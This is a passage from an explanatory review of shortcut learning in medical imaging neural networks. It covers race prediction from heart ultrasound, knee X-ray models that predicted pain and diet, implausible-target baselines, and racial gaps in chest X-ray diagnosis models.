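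The team combined 17 such entries with age and sex in a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, without using any images. The formula distinguished White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.62, slightly better than the 0.59 from the videos. Some of these illnesses change the heart in ways that ultrasound shows. High blood pressure, for instance, can thicken the heart muscle. A network that detected such changes could predict race this well without any other information about race. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity even from vital signs alone.

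However, 0.59 is easy to exceed. When the team combined four views of the heart, the AUC for White patients at Cedars-Sinai rose to 0.71, well above the result from the records. As with the X-rays, the network may have detected how severe an illness was, or illnesses that nobody had recorded. It may also have used something unrelated to illness. But a network can't detect every diagnosis from a video of the heart, so illness may contribute less to its predictions than the 0.62 suggests.

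In the chest X-ray study, familiar confounders predicted race about as weakly as the records did here. The X-ray networks predicted it far better than those confounders, but the ultrasound networks did little better than the records.

### Removing or reversing the tie

Duffy's experiment shows how much a confounder can improve a model's score. More recent studies have mostly trained models on data where the confounder is correlated with the label, then measured how much worse they perform on patients for whom it isn't.

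Müller and Berens trained a network to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, on X-rays in which the diagnosis matched the patient's sex 95 percent of the time. The AUC was 0.79 both on the ordinary test patients and on a test set with no correlation between sex and diagnosis, so neither test made the network's reliance on sex obvious. On a test set with the correlation reversed, the AUC fell to 0.46. When the researchers resampled the training images to weaken the correlation, the AUC rose to 0.88 on the uncorrelated test set and 0.84 on the reversed one. The network could have learned to detect effusion much better, but using sex was an easier way to get most of the training answers right.

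They also varied the strength of the tie. Methods for reducing shortcuts helped with sex and pleural effusion when the tie was between 70 and 85 percent, but with an artificial filter applied to retinal scans only from about 90 percent. How much a network relies on a confounder therefore depends on the confounder and the task as well as on the strength of the tie. Duffy's videos contained little direct evidence of race that a network could use instead of sex.

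Artificial cues are useful because researchers know exactly what they are. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), researchers added random noise to X-rays and skin images to imitate the traces a scanner leaves. They varied how closely the noise correlated with the diagnosis in the training images and kept it balanced in the test images.

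In pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, the usual confounder is the hospital, because each laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue a little differently. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, raised the association between hospital and diagnosis in five steps from 0 to 1, on a scale where an 80/20 split between two equally large groups counts as 0.6. The test slides had no such association. Across four diagnostic tasks and six large pretrained models, accuracy generally fell as the association grew stronger, though two of the models lost little accuracy on one of the breast cancer tasks. A standard statistical correction for differences between hospitals lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 comparisons.

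Such a shortcut can be dangerous for individual patients. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant piece of tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, looked for a way to predict which models are prone to such errors. They checked whether a model's internal features place a tissue sample closer to the same kind of tissue from another hospital or to a different kind from the same hospital. On their main dataset, between 9 and 99 percent of samples, depending on the model, were closer to the different tissue from the same hospital. Models that grouped samples more strongly by tissue than by hospital also lost less accuracy to shortcuts.

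All these tests need someone to suspect a particular confounder and record it, but nobody needs to see it in the image. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, use such records to search for hidden shortcuts. They train one network to diagnose a disease on data balanced by sex and another to predict sex, then compare how these two and the diagnostic network under test rank the regions of an image by importance. The network under test may be using sex if its ranking is more like the sex network's than the balanced network's ranking is. The measure responded to the strength of the link between sex and disease in both chest X-rays and brain scans. Two networks can rely on the same region for different reasons, so similar rankings suggest a shortcut but don't prove it. The method could also test whether the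 race network for Duffy's videos relies on the same parts of the picture as the networks for sex and age.

### Why the result may not apply to other images

Duffy's experiment shows that a network can appear to predict race by detecting a confounder, but not that this happened in chest X-rays. Duffy and colleagues say they cannot extend their findings to other kinds of image.

*An investigation into the causes of race bias*, which predicted race from magnetic resonance scans of the heart, gives a reason for caution. The researchers selected 218 Black and 218 White volunteers from UK Biobank, matched on age and sex and all scanned at one site on one model of scanner. A network told the two groups apart with 96 percent accuracy, which age, sex and the choice of hospital cannot explain. The Black volunteers had a slightly higher body-mass index, but by the bell-curve conversion that difference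 alone would give an AUC of only about 0.60. The researchers did not match the groups on illness or smoking, and they tested on only 84 people, but a result this high is hard to attribute to confounders as weak as those in the ultrasound study.

Accuracy was still 91 percent when the researchers blurred the heart, but fell to 55 percent, close to guessing, when they cropped the scans to the heart. The cropped result may understate how much information about race the heart contains, because a network given only expert-drawn outlines of the heart chambers was 74 percent accurate. But those outlines also showed the heart's position in the image, which cropping removed.

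This suggests another reason race prediction from ultrasound was weak. An ultrasound video shows a narrow wedge of the body, most of it heart, while an X-ray also shows the shoulders and the whole chest wall. If the cue is mainly in the fat, muscle and skin around the heart, it would be strong in X-rays and heart scans and weak in ultrasound, whether or not the groups differed in age, sex or illness.

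Shortcuts through illness and age probably explain much of the weak prediction from ultrasound. The 0.71 from the combined views remains unexplained, and nobody has repeated that test on patients matched for illness, age and sex together.

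## Pain and diet from the same knee X-rays

The Osteoarthritis Initiative is an American archive of knee X-rays, funded by the National Institutes of Health. From 2004, researchers followed 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 for up to ten years. Nearly all had knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint gradually wears down, or were at risk of it. They came back regularly for X-rays and answered questions about their pain, habits and diet.

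Two teams each trained a ResNet-18, a small neural network, on these X-rays and drew opposite lessons. One team predicted how much the knees hurt and concluded that radiologists had been overlooking causes of pain, especially in Black patients. The other predicted who avoids refried beans and concluded that such a prediction proves very little by itself.

### Pain that the standard grade misses

Radiologists rate the severity of knee arthritis with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 for a healthy joint to 4 for a badly worn one. The grade predicts pain poorly. Some people with a grade of 4 feel almost nothing, while some with a grade of 0 are in severe pain. Black Americans also report more pain than White Americans with the same grade. This may be because factors outside the knee, such as stress, make the same damage hurt more. Or the grade, which doctors developed decades ago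 in White British populations, may miss some of the damage. The explanation matters for treatment, because surgery can help only with causes inside the knee.

In 2021, Emma Pierson and four colleagues tried to settle this by training a network on patients' own pain scores instead of radiologists' grades. The score comes from a questionnaire and runs from 100 (no pain) down to 0, and the team counted 86.1 or less as severe pain. They had 36,369 observations from 4,172 people, each of one knee at one visit. They kept 1,295 of those people aside for the final test. The network received an X-ray of both knees. The team also trained it to predict 19 features that radiologists had graded, such as bony spurs, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns.

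The network's predictions explained 16 percent of the variation in pain (R² 0.16), compared with 10 percent for the standard grade. Both figures are low, but the team was mainly interested in gaps in pain between groups. They measured how many points of each gap remained among people with the same grade, then among people with the same network score.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap at the same grade | Gap at the same network score |
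|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9 percent of the racial gap and the network for 43 percent (95 percent interval, 33 to 56). If surgeons judged severity by the network's score, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for a joint replacement would double from 11 to 22 percent. The team calls this estimate speculative because they had no data on how surgeons decide.

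### From the picture to the knee

Slides about the study on the National Academies website state the inference behind it, that if an image of the knee predicts the pain, the pain is in the knee and not in the head. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, wrote that the team had set out to answer the question definitively. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the work as a case study of an algorithm built to remedy health disparities, and *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* lists the result next to the retinal predictions as a remarkable finding.

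A group at Dartmouth Health, a New Hampshire hospital network, first reasoned in much the same way. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on about 53,000 single-knee images from the archive and got an R² of 0.14 for pain. They treated such figures as a lower bound on how much of the pain comes from the knee's structure. They had cropped the images closely around the joint, partly to remove marks that could reveal where an image was taken.

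They also reported that the network flagged 56 percent of the painful knees that radiologists had graded 0. A coin toss would flag 50 percent. Without the number of painless knees the network also flagged, the figure is weak evidence that it found something the radiologists missed.

The group then trained a ResNet-18 to tell which clinical centre an X-ray came from (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*). It was right more than 95 percent of the time. Patients and their outcomes differed between the centres, so the centre was a possible shortcut here too.

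### Beans and beer

Later that year the group published a deliberately absurd experiment. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays who avoids refried beans and who avoids beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the archive supplied over 25,000 X-rays. It quotes the researchers as saying that the models had found no "hidden truth about beans or beer" but that the results were not mere chance.

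The team traced the predictions to other things a network can learn from the same X-rays. ZME Science, a popular science site, reports that networks identified sex with 98.7 percent accuracy, clinical site with 98.2 percent and race with 92.1 percent. The figure for race is less striking than it looks, because a program that called nobody Black would have been right for about 84 percent of the people in Pierson's test group. Networks could also identify the X-ray machine's manufacturer and the year the X-ray was taken. People can see some of the clues to the site, such as where the technician placed a label or which areas the archive blacked out to protect patients' privacy.

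Each of these can help a network predict diet. If men drink more beer than women, a network that recognises sex can predict beer drinking better than chance. If people in one city eat more refried beans, a network that recognises the site can do the same for refried beans. No single clue is likely to be enough. By the formula from the ultrasound section, a network that recognised sex perfectly and used nothing else would reach 0.73 only if the share of men were 46 percentage points higher among beer drinkers than among abstainers. Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be ‘Double-Edged Sword’ in Medical Research* attributes the predictions to a combination of race, sex, city and machine.

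The researchers caution, as quoted in Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, that a network able to learn the year or the site could use them for another task, but doesn't necessarily do so. For the same reason, these accuracies alone can't explain away the pain result.

### Why removing a cue barely helped

The team's attempts to remove the shortcuts were only marginally successful, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t*. Hill explains there that a network prevented from learning one clue will learn another it had previously ignored.

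An example shows why this is so hard. Suppose the AUC of 0.73 for beer came from four unrelated clues of equal strength. By the bell-curve formulas used earlier, each clue alone would have an AUC of about 0.62, and removing one would lower the total only to 0.70. If one of the clues was the X-ray machine, a researcher who erased every trace of it might conclude that it had hardly mattered, although it had contributed as much as each of the others.

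Some clues are also part of the anatomy, so researchers can't black them out as they would a label. Men's knees are larger than women's on average, and any X-ray detailed enough to show arthritis will show that too. Hill and colleagues conclude that cleaning up the images beforehand isn't enough, and that researchers who say they have found new medical information in images should meet a higher standard of proof.

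### Implausible targets as a floor

The diet experiment suggests a general procedure, the implausible-target test. Researchers train the same model on the same data to predict something the input should not reveal. The score shows how well the model can predict using shortcuts alone, and it gives a baseline for judging other predictions from the same data.

This differs from training on shuffled labels, as Delavari's team did with retinas. Shuffling breaks every link between the picture and the label, including those through sex, age and hospital, which real answers about beans keep. The score on shuffled labels therefore shows only what chance can produce. A network with an AUC of 0.63 for pain could easily beat a shuffled control and still do no better than the bean model.

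For a fair comparison, the two networks need the same images, the same split of patients and a similar number of positive cases. The comparison also needs more than one implausible target, because beans and beer gave floors that differ by 0.10 on the same X-rays, presumably because beer drinking is more closely linked to traits such as sex than eating beans is. A researcher with a hundred-item questionnaire could train a network on each item and see where the target of interest ranks among them.

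If a score falls below the floor, the kinds of shortcuts available in the data could have produced it, so the score alone is not evidence of anything new, though it doesn't refute the finding either. A score above the floor is better evidence, but the target may have stronger links to sex or site than eating beans does. Researchers therefore also need to estimate a floor for the target itself, by predicting it from everything else the image is known to reveal. Gerrits's team did this for testosterone and found that age and sex predicted it better than the retinal network did.

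*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review, found that most studies in the field don't report or test for shortcut learning. Its title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. *Use of machine learning in osteoarthritis research* reviewed 46 articles up to July 2021 and found that 46 percent used the knee archive, while only 7 percent of all the articles included external validation. A shortcut in this archive could therefore affect much of what researchers believe about arthritis and AI.

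### Does pain clear the floor?

The Dartmouth group's own pain study is the most direct comparison because it used the same archive and the same type of network as the diet study. It reports an AUC of 0.78 for extreme pain, defined as a score below 40. For milder thresholds, it reports the shares of painful and of painless knees that the network classified correctly, which the bell-curve formula converts into approximate AUCs.

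| Target | AUC |
|---|---|
| Avoids refried beans | 0.63 |
| Pain score below 90 | about 0.66 |
| Pain score below 80 | about 0.71 |
| Avoids beer | 0.73 |
| Pain score below 40 | 0.78 |

Judged by raw scores, the X-rays don't predict pain clearly better than they predict diet. At ordinary pain thresholds, the score for pain falls between the scores for beans and beer. Only extreme pain scores higher than both, and that score is uncertain because it is based on 246 of 10,699 test images, many of them repeat images of the same people. Pierson's network probably wouldn't rank much higher, since its R² of 0.16 is close to the Dartmouth group's 0.14.

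Pain scores are also noisy in a way that answers about beer may not be. Hill and colleagues note that, in this age range, a person's score must change by at least 20 points to clearly exceed measurement error. Noise lowers the AUC even if the network measures the joint perfectly, so the comparison with beer is somewhat biased against pain.

The floor for pain itself is more informative. In Pierson's data, 16 percent of the test patients were Black, the racial gap was 10.6 points and the typical spread of pain scores was 16.2 points. A network that recognised race perfectly and learned nothing else would have

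R² = 0.16 × 0.84 × (10.6 / 16.2)² ≈ 0.06,

more than a third of what the actual network achieved. Body weight, sex and site would raise this further. Pierson's team could not compare their result with the diet models, which came three years later, but they did check for many of the same confounders.

### Checks that the diet models would have failed

The table lists the main checks. The last column gives the predicted result for a diet model that relies on sex, race, weight and site.

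| Check | Pain network | Diet model |
|---|---|---|
| Test on a site left out of training | Average R² of 0.13, compared with 0.14 for the original network | Would lose what it got from the site but keep sex, race and weight |
| Hold race, income and education constant | Pain per predicted point falls from 0.94 to 0.83 | Would weaken, but sex and weight would remain |
| Hold site, date, age, sex, weight, smoking, drinking and other facts constant | Falls from 0.94 to 0.77 | Should fall close to zero |
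| Compare the score with 19 known signs of arthritis | They explain 73 percent of its variation | Would explain much less |
| Follow patients over time | Higher scores precede more pain and more visible damage | Might pass weakly, since weight also predicts both |

The test on new sites is the most familiar of these, but it would have been the wrong one to rely on. It shows that the pain network did not depend much on recognising a site. It would not have revealed that the beer model relied partly on patients' sex, because men drink more beer than women in most places.

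Pierson's team also made heat maps by covering small patches of the X-ray in turn, as Dieck's team did with retinas. In the example they show, the joint and its surroundings mattered most, with no sign that the network relied on labels or other artefacts. This would rule out reliance on a label in the corner, but the network could have estimated sex or weight from the joint itself. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study that covered different parts of medical images, had the same limitation with eye photographs. Its method could improve on the heat maps. If researchers covered the joint in every image and retrained the network, and it could still predict pain, much of the prediction would have to come from outside the joint.

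The check that held many facts constant is the hardest for a diet model to pass. How much of the pain prediction survives it can be worked out from the published figures. The controls explained 32 percent of the variation in the network's score, which leaves 68 percent. What the score then adds to the prediction of pain is

0.16 × (0.77 / 0.94)² × 0.68 ≈ 0.07.

So a little less than half of the original R² of 0.16 remains after the controls. If Hill and colleagues are right about how the models that predict bean and beer consumption work, the same controls should remove almost all of those models' predictive power. The pain result passes this minimum test, since the X-rays contain information about pain that doesn't come from the site, the date or the patient's age, sex and weight.

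That much isn't surprising, because the standard grade also predicts pain from the X-ray. The claim of a discovery depends on whether the network found signs in the knee that radiologists don't already grade. The 19 known signs left 27 percent of the variation in the score unexplained. This unexplained part is the possible discovery, and by the same calculation it adds about 0.04 to the R² for pain. Some of that 0.04 may come from ordinary damage, because the archive's radiologists graded most of the 19 features only in people who developed arthritis in at least one knee, and Pierson's team had to assume that everybody else had none of them.

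A simpler explanation is also consistent with both checks. The network could be adding an estimate of who the patient is to the arthritis that radiologists can already see. When researchers hold the facts about the patient constant, the visible arthritis still predicts pain. When they hold the known signs of arthritis constant, the estimate of the patient still predicts it. Each check removes only one of the two parts, so neither can rule out this explanation. A single analysis could test it by holding the 19 signs, the facts about the patient, and race, income and education constant at the same time, but the published checks control for them separately.

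### Where the 43 percent comes from

The same problem affects the main result about race. The gap that remains among patients with the same network score is

remaining gap = 10.6 − b × D,

where D is how much more pain the network predicts for Black patients on average, and b is how many points of real pain go with one predicted point among patients of the same race.

A network that detected only race would have a large D, but its b would be zero because its score would not help predict which of two Black patients had more pain, so it would explain none of the gap. Pierson's team tested this possibility and rejected it because their score also predicted pain within each racial group, and did so better than the standard grade.

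A network that used both knee damage and race would be harder to catch. Suppose the visible damage in Black patients' knees justifies predicting 1 point more pain, and the network adds another 4 points whenever it recognises that a patient is Black. The score would still track pain within each group, so b could be about 1. D would be 5, leaving a gap of 5.6 points. The network would appear to explain 47 percent of the original gap, although the visible damage accounted for only 9 percent.

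One of the team's experiments limits how much of the result can come from such a mixture. They trained a network on data that excluded all Black patients. It could not have learned from this data that Black patients report more pain, but it still explained about 20 percent of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did. Networks trained on diverse samples of the same size explained a little over 40 percent on average, or 4.9 times as much as the standard grade.

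Pierson's team interprets the difference as a benefit of diversity, because a network whose training data include Black patients can learn which damage causes pain in their knees. But the network could also learn from the same data to treat race itself as a sign of pain. Overall accuracy would improve in either case. Among Black patients alone, a network that had learned about their knees should become better at telling which of them are in more pain, while one that had learned to recognise race would raise its predictions for all of them and rank them no better than before.

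The magnetic resonance scans, available for about a fifth of the observations, also fit both readings. They show cartilage and other soft tissue that X-rays miss, yet radiologists' ratings of them explained only 2 percent of the racial gap in that group, while the network's score explained 52 percent. The rating system for scans may miss the same damage as the one for X-rays, or the network's extra information may not be about joint damage. The team had also reduced the ratings to ten yes-or-no entries, which could have hidden a real difference in severity.

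If a severity score rises because of what is wrong with a knee, the patient may get an operation that radiologists would have wrongly denied, but a score that rises because the patient is Black could lead to surgery on a joint that isn't causing the pain.

### Should plausibility count?

Hill and colleagues say that a network should not be able to predict their targets from a knee X-ray. Someone could object that this standard would have rejected the prediction of sex from the retina, which seemed just as impossible in 2017 but probably reflects real differences between eyes. Researchers who dismissed every result that made no sense to them could never learn anything surprising from a model.

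The choice of targets is also open to question, because diet is related to knees. People who drink a lot of beer may weigh more, and weight shows on an X-ray in the soft tissue and in the wear on the joint. Heavy drinking can also weaken bones. Some of the AUC of 0.73 may therefore come from differences in people's bodies rather than from labels or machines, and a small part might even come from the effects of beer itself.

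The test uses plausibility only to choose a comparison. If it used plausibility to judge the finding, the first objection would be decisive. Nobody has to decide in advance whether an image can reveal pain or sex. An equivalent test for the retina would train a network on the same photographs to predict something like whether a person likes beans. If that network had also reached 0.97, Poplin's result would have looked much weaker.

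Diet does leave real traces in the body, but a pain network can use most of them too. Weight, for example, is a proxy for both beer drinking and pain, and the floor is supposed to include what proxies contribute. A direct effect of beer on bone, however, would make the floor too high and the test too strict, so researchers might miss a real discovery but wouldn't announce a false one. They could look for such an effect by comparing drinkers and abstainers of the same sex, age, weight and site. If the network could still distinguish the two groups, beer would be a bad choice of implausible target, and the effect would possibly be an interesting finding.

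The less plausible a claim is, the more evidence we should ask for. The claim that eating beans leaves a mark on the knee was very unlikely to begin with, and an AUC of 0.63 hardly makes it more likely, because shortcuts would produce the same number. The retinal claim also seemed unlikely at first, but unlike the bean claim, it gained support from experiments that a model relying on a shortcut would probably have failed, such as the German study that examined men and women at the same centres with the same camera.

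The two knee studies also show that people can trust a result too readily when it sounds plausible. A link between knee X-rays and knee pain sounds reasonable, so people naturally assume that the network found signs of the pain in the joint. Nobody assumes this when a network predicts from a knee X-ray whether someone eats beans, although the studies used the same kind of network and image and got similar raw scores. In a Maine Public story republished by Ocean State Media, Hill says that people presume such an association must come from something in the physiology, which is not necessarily true.

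Responses to the diet study have mostly treated it as a warning about AI in general. Medical Independent (2025), an Irish publication for doctors, presented it as an example of "algorithm unfairness", in which models rely on incorrect correlations. But the diet models' correlations were probably correct. Men may well drink more beer, and diets may well differ between sites. The mistake would be to conclude that beer had changed the knees. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, from June 2026, mentions the study right after discussing the danger that networks find patterns in random numbers. That problem is different and easier to solve, because such patterns disappear when researchers test the network on new patients, while a real link between beer and sex does not.

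Pierson's team wrote that their findings needed validation in independent populations. The *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024) would suit this, as it has X-rays and pain scores from more than 80,000 patients in Atlanta, about 40 percent of them African American. With that many Black patients, researchers could train and test a network on them alone, so that recognising race would not help it. They could also train it to predict an implausible target taken from the same medical records. Until someone runs these tests, it will be unclear whether the network's additional information about pain comes from damage that radiologists overlook or from guessing characteristics of the patient, such as race.

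## Whether chest X-ray diagnosis models use race

Hospitals want networks that find disease in chest X-rays and have no reason to run one that predicts race. For patients, it matters whether the networks that find disease also detect race, and whether this changes the diagnosis.

The worry began with *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, a study that did not try to predict race. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and four colleagues trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, on three public collections with 707,626 X-rays in total. One of its outputs was a score for "no finding", meaning that the X-ray showed none of the listed diseases. The team turned these scores into yes-or-no answers with one cut-off for all patients, then counted how often the network wrongly classified ill patients as healthy. In the Boston collection, the only one for which they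 had patients' race, this happened more often to Black and Hispanic patients. It also happened more often to women, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, whose incomes are often low.

The opposite error, labelling a healthy patient as ill, was less common in the same groups. The team thought this suggested selective underdiagnosis, because a network that was less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds. They suspected the data was the cause, since doctors already underdiagnose some of these groups and the labels came from doctors' reports. They also warned that networks can detect race, but they didn't test whether this caused the errors. The network might have missed more illness in Black patients because it detected their race, or because they differed from other patients in age or type of disease.

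### Encoding and use

A network encodes race if researchers can read race from its internal features. It uses race if race changes its answers.

A network can encode race without using it to diagnose disease because of how it is built. Most of its layers turn the picture into a list of numbers called features, 1,024 of them in a DenseNet-121. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for a disease. To measure encoding, researchers freeze the earlier layers, replace the last one, and train only the new layer to predict race. Its AUC indicates how much information about race the features contain.

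But the new layer has its own weights. Suppose a network has two features and adds them to get the disease score. Patient A has the values 3 and 1, and patient B has 1 and 3, so both score 4. A new layer that subtracts the second value from the first gives 2 for A and −2 for B. If every Black patient had A's values and every White patient had B's, this layer would predict race perfectly, even though race made no difference to the diagnosis.

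Ben Glocker and three colleagues at Imperial College London ran the frozen-feature test on several networks for *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. These are the AUCs for race on the Stanford collection:

| What the frozen layers had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Diagnosing White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
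| Sorting everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had never seen an X-ray, so it could not have learned to look for race in one. Its features still predicted race as well as those of the diagnostic network, and even a network with random weights preserved much of the information. Success at predicting race from a network's features therefore mostly shows that X-rays contain information about race. Gichoya's team had run the same test on diagnostic networks and warned that race might influence the networks' decisions. Glocker's team compares the test to a medical test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

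To measure how much a network uses race, researchers have to examine its diagnoses. They can compare its errors across racial groups after matching the groups on other characteristics, or they can change how much race information the network has and see whether its errors change.

### Errors after balancing the patients

Black patients were younger on average than White and Asian patients, by five to eight years at Stanford and two to five in Boston. The diagnostic network tended to place younger patients close to those with no finding, so even a network that didn't respond to race could miss more illness in Black patients because of their age.

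To check this, Glocker's team tested the same networks on new test sets, drawn from the old ones so that the racial groups matched in size and disease rates and were similar in age. For "no finding", the table gives errors per 100 ill patients, and for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), it gives errors per 100 patients with the condition.

| Error | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
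| Ill but declared healthy, Boston | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| The same, balanced | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Ill but declared healthy, Stanford | 20 | 20 | 23 |
| The same, balanced | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Missed effusion, Boston | 16 | 16 | 21 |
| The same, balanced | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Missed effusion, Stanford | 23 | 22 | 29 |
| The same, balanced | 22 | 20 | 28 |

Balancing removed nearly all of the gap for "no finding", which had raised the worry, so that gap came mostly from age and disease rates, not from race itself. A network with this weakness would still miss more illnesses in Black patients, because they are younger in the actual hospitals. For effusion, the gap between Black and White patients stayed at five or six points.

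Glocker's team also tested each network at the other hospital and found similar gaps. A network trained at Stanford classified 25 percent of ill Black patients in Boston as healthy, compared with 19 percent of White patients. The team suggests that the gaps come from the makeup of the test set rather than a bias the network learned. But a network trained at either hospital could have learned to predict effusions less often in Black patients, because they had fewer effusions at both (33 versus 41 percent of X-rays at Stanford, 16 versus 27 percent in Boston).

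The team then examined the features with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the next, and so on. In the diagnostic network, the first direction separated patients by disease, and Black and White patients did not differ significantly along it. Another network, trained to predict disease, race and sex together, encoded race much more strongly but was no better at finding disease. So race seems to help little with diagnosis.

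However, the final scores for effusion still differed between Black and White patients. The team found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but acknowledged that its plots could miss a weak link. Errors in the labels could also cause the difference. If doctors systematically misdiagnose one group, drawing a balanced set of patients doesn't correct those errors.

The result was worse for a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that others adapt to their own tasks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined one pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. In a balanced sample of Stanford patients, the model's features differed between races or sexes along their main directions in 10 of 12 comparisons, compared with 4 of 12 for the ordinary diagnostic network. Effusion detectors built on the foundation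 model performed about 11 percent worse for Black patients than on average across groups. But they were also worse overall than the ordinary network, so the stronger encoding of race isn't the only possible reason for the gap. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that another foundation model had larger gaps between groups than radiologists did and encoded more about race.

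### One cut-off for everyone

In the balanced test sets, Black patients had more missed effusions but fewer false alarms than White patients. False alarms per 100 were 18 for Black patients and 21 for White patients at Stanford, and 16 and 22 in Boston. Seyyed-Kalantari's team had found the same combination, which arises whenever one group's scores are lower overall and everybody has the same cut-off.

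Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a spread of 1. In group A, patients without the disease score 0 on average and patients with it score 2. In group B, everyone scores 0.4 lower. With the cut-off at 1, the errors are:

| | AUC | False alarms per 100 without the disease | Missed per 100 with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.92 | 16 | 16 |
| Group B | 0.92 | 8 | 27 |

The network ranks patients equally well in both groups. Lowering the cut-off for group B to 0.6 would make the errors equal without retraining.

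In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Mahshad Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether this is the usual pattern. They froze nine public image networks and trained a separate final layer on each for each of 13 findings, for a total of 117 models. Each model had a single cut-off, set to catch 80 percent of the positive cases in a validation set. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest values among racial groups.

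| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in false alarms | 107 | 54 |
| Median gap in false alarms per 100 X-rays | 12 | 6 |
| Models with a significant gap in AUC | 0 | 0 |
| Median gap in AUC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| AUC gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| AUC gap needed for significance, roughly | 0.082 | 0.065 |

In Boston, the group with the fewest false alarms also had the most missed findings in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as chance would produce. Among patients under 40, the typical model raised false alarms on 13 percent of X-rays of Hispanic patients and 28 percent of X-rays of White patients. It caught 50 percent of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70 percent in White patients. Differences in age and X-ray angle explain part of the gap in false alarms. When the team compared only patients of similar age at the same hospital whose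 X-rays were taken from the same angle, the gap was still significant in 88 models.

The absence of significant AUC gaps makes large differences in ranking unlikely, but it is little evidence against moderate ones. The highest of several group values always exceeds the lowest, so a gap has to be well above zero to be meaningful, and in Boston the test would often miss a real gap of 0.06. The team measured the test's sensitivity by shuffling the race labels and then adding random noise to the scores of the smallest group. Noise that produced a typical AUC gap of 0.042 gave a significant result in only 25 percent of tests, and noise that produced a gap of 0.078 did so in 64 percent.

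Equal AUCs also wouldn't show that a model ignores race. A model that subtracted 0.4 from every Black patient's score would be using race directly, but the order of patients within each group wouldn't change, so each group's AUC would stay the same. The subtraction would create a gap in false alarms between groups, but milder disease in one group could produce the same gap.

Lotfinia's team also found that the gap in false alarms was roughly 9 per 100 with an untrained network, about as large as with the public ones. The gap therefore doesn't depend on anything the networks learned in pretraining. It could still involve race, because the team trained the last layer on diagnoses, and Glocker's results show that even random features contain information about race, which that layer could use.

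The study suggests that hospitals should check the cut-off before retraining a model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had objected to separate cut-offs for each group because race has unclear boundaries, people's answers about it can vary, and small groups have too few patients to set a cut-off reliably. Lotter's method sets the cut-off by X-ray view, so it doesn't require knowing anyone's race.

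### Models that encode more or less

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 diagnostic networks on the Boston collection, varying the disease, the settings and the training method. For effusion, they measured how well each network's frozen features predicted race and how much the share of missed effusions differed between Black and White patients. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlations reported for other pairs of disease and patient attribute ranged from 0.59, for pneumothorax and sex, to 0.82, for "no finding" and age.

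Squaring 0.71 gives 0.50, so differences in encoding account statistically for about half of the variation in the gap, but they don't necessarily cause it. Some training settings may make a network extract more information of every kind from the image, including race, and also change its errors. Part of the correlation also arises because the disease score is computed from the same features that are used to predict race. Anything that pushes the scores of Black and White patients apart, including a difference in age, therefore makes race a little easier to predict from those features. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models exploit demographic shortcuts, but also note that a model may encode an attribute without using it.

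Several training methods that correct for such shortcuts reduced the gaps in Boston with little loss of AUC. The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was weak. The correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race.

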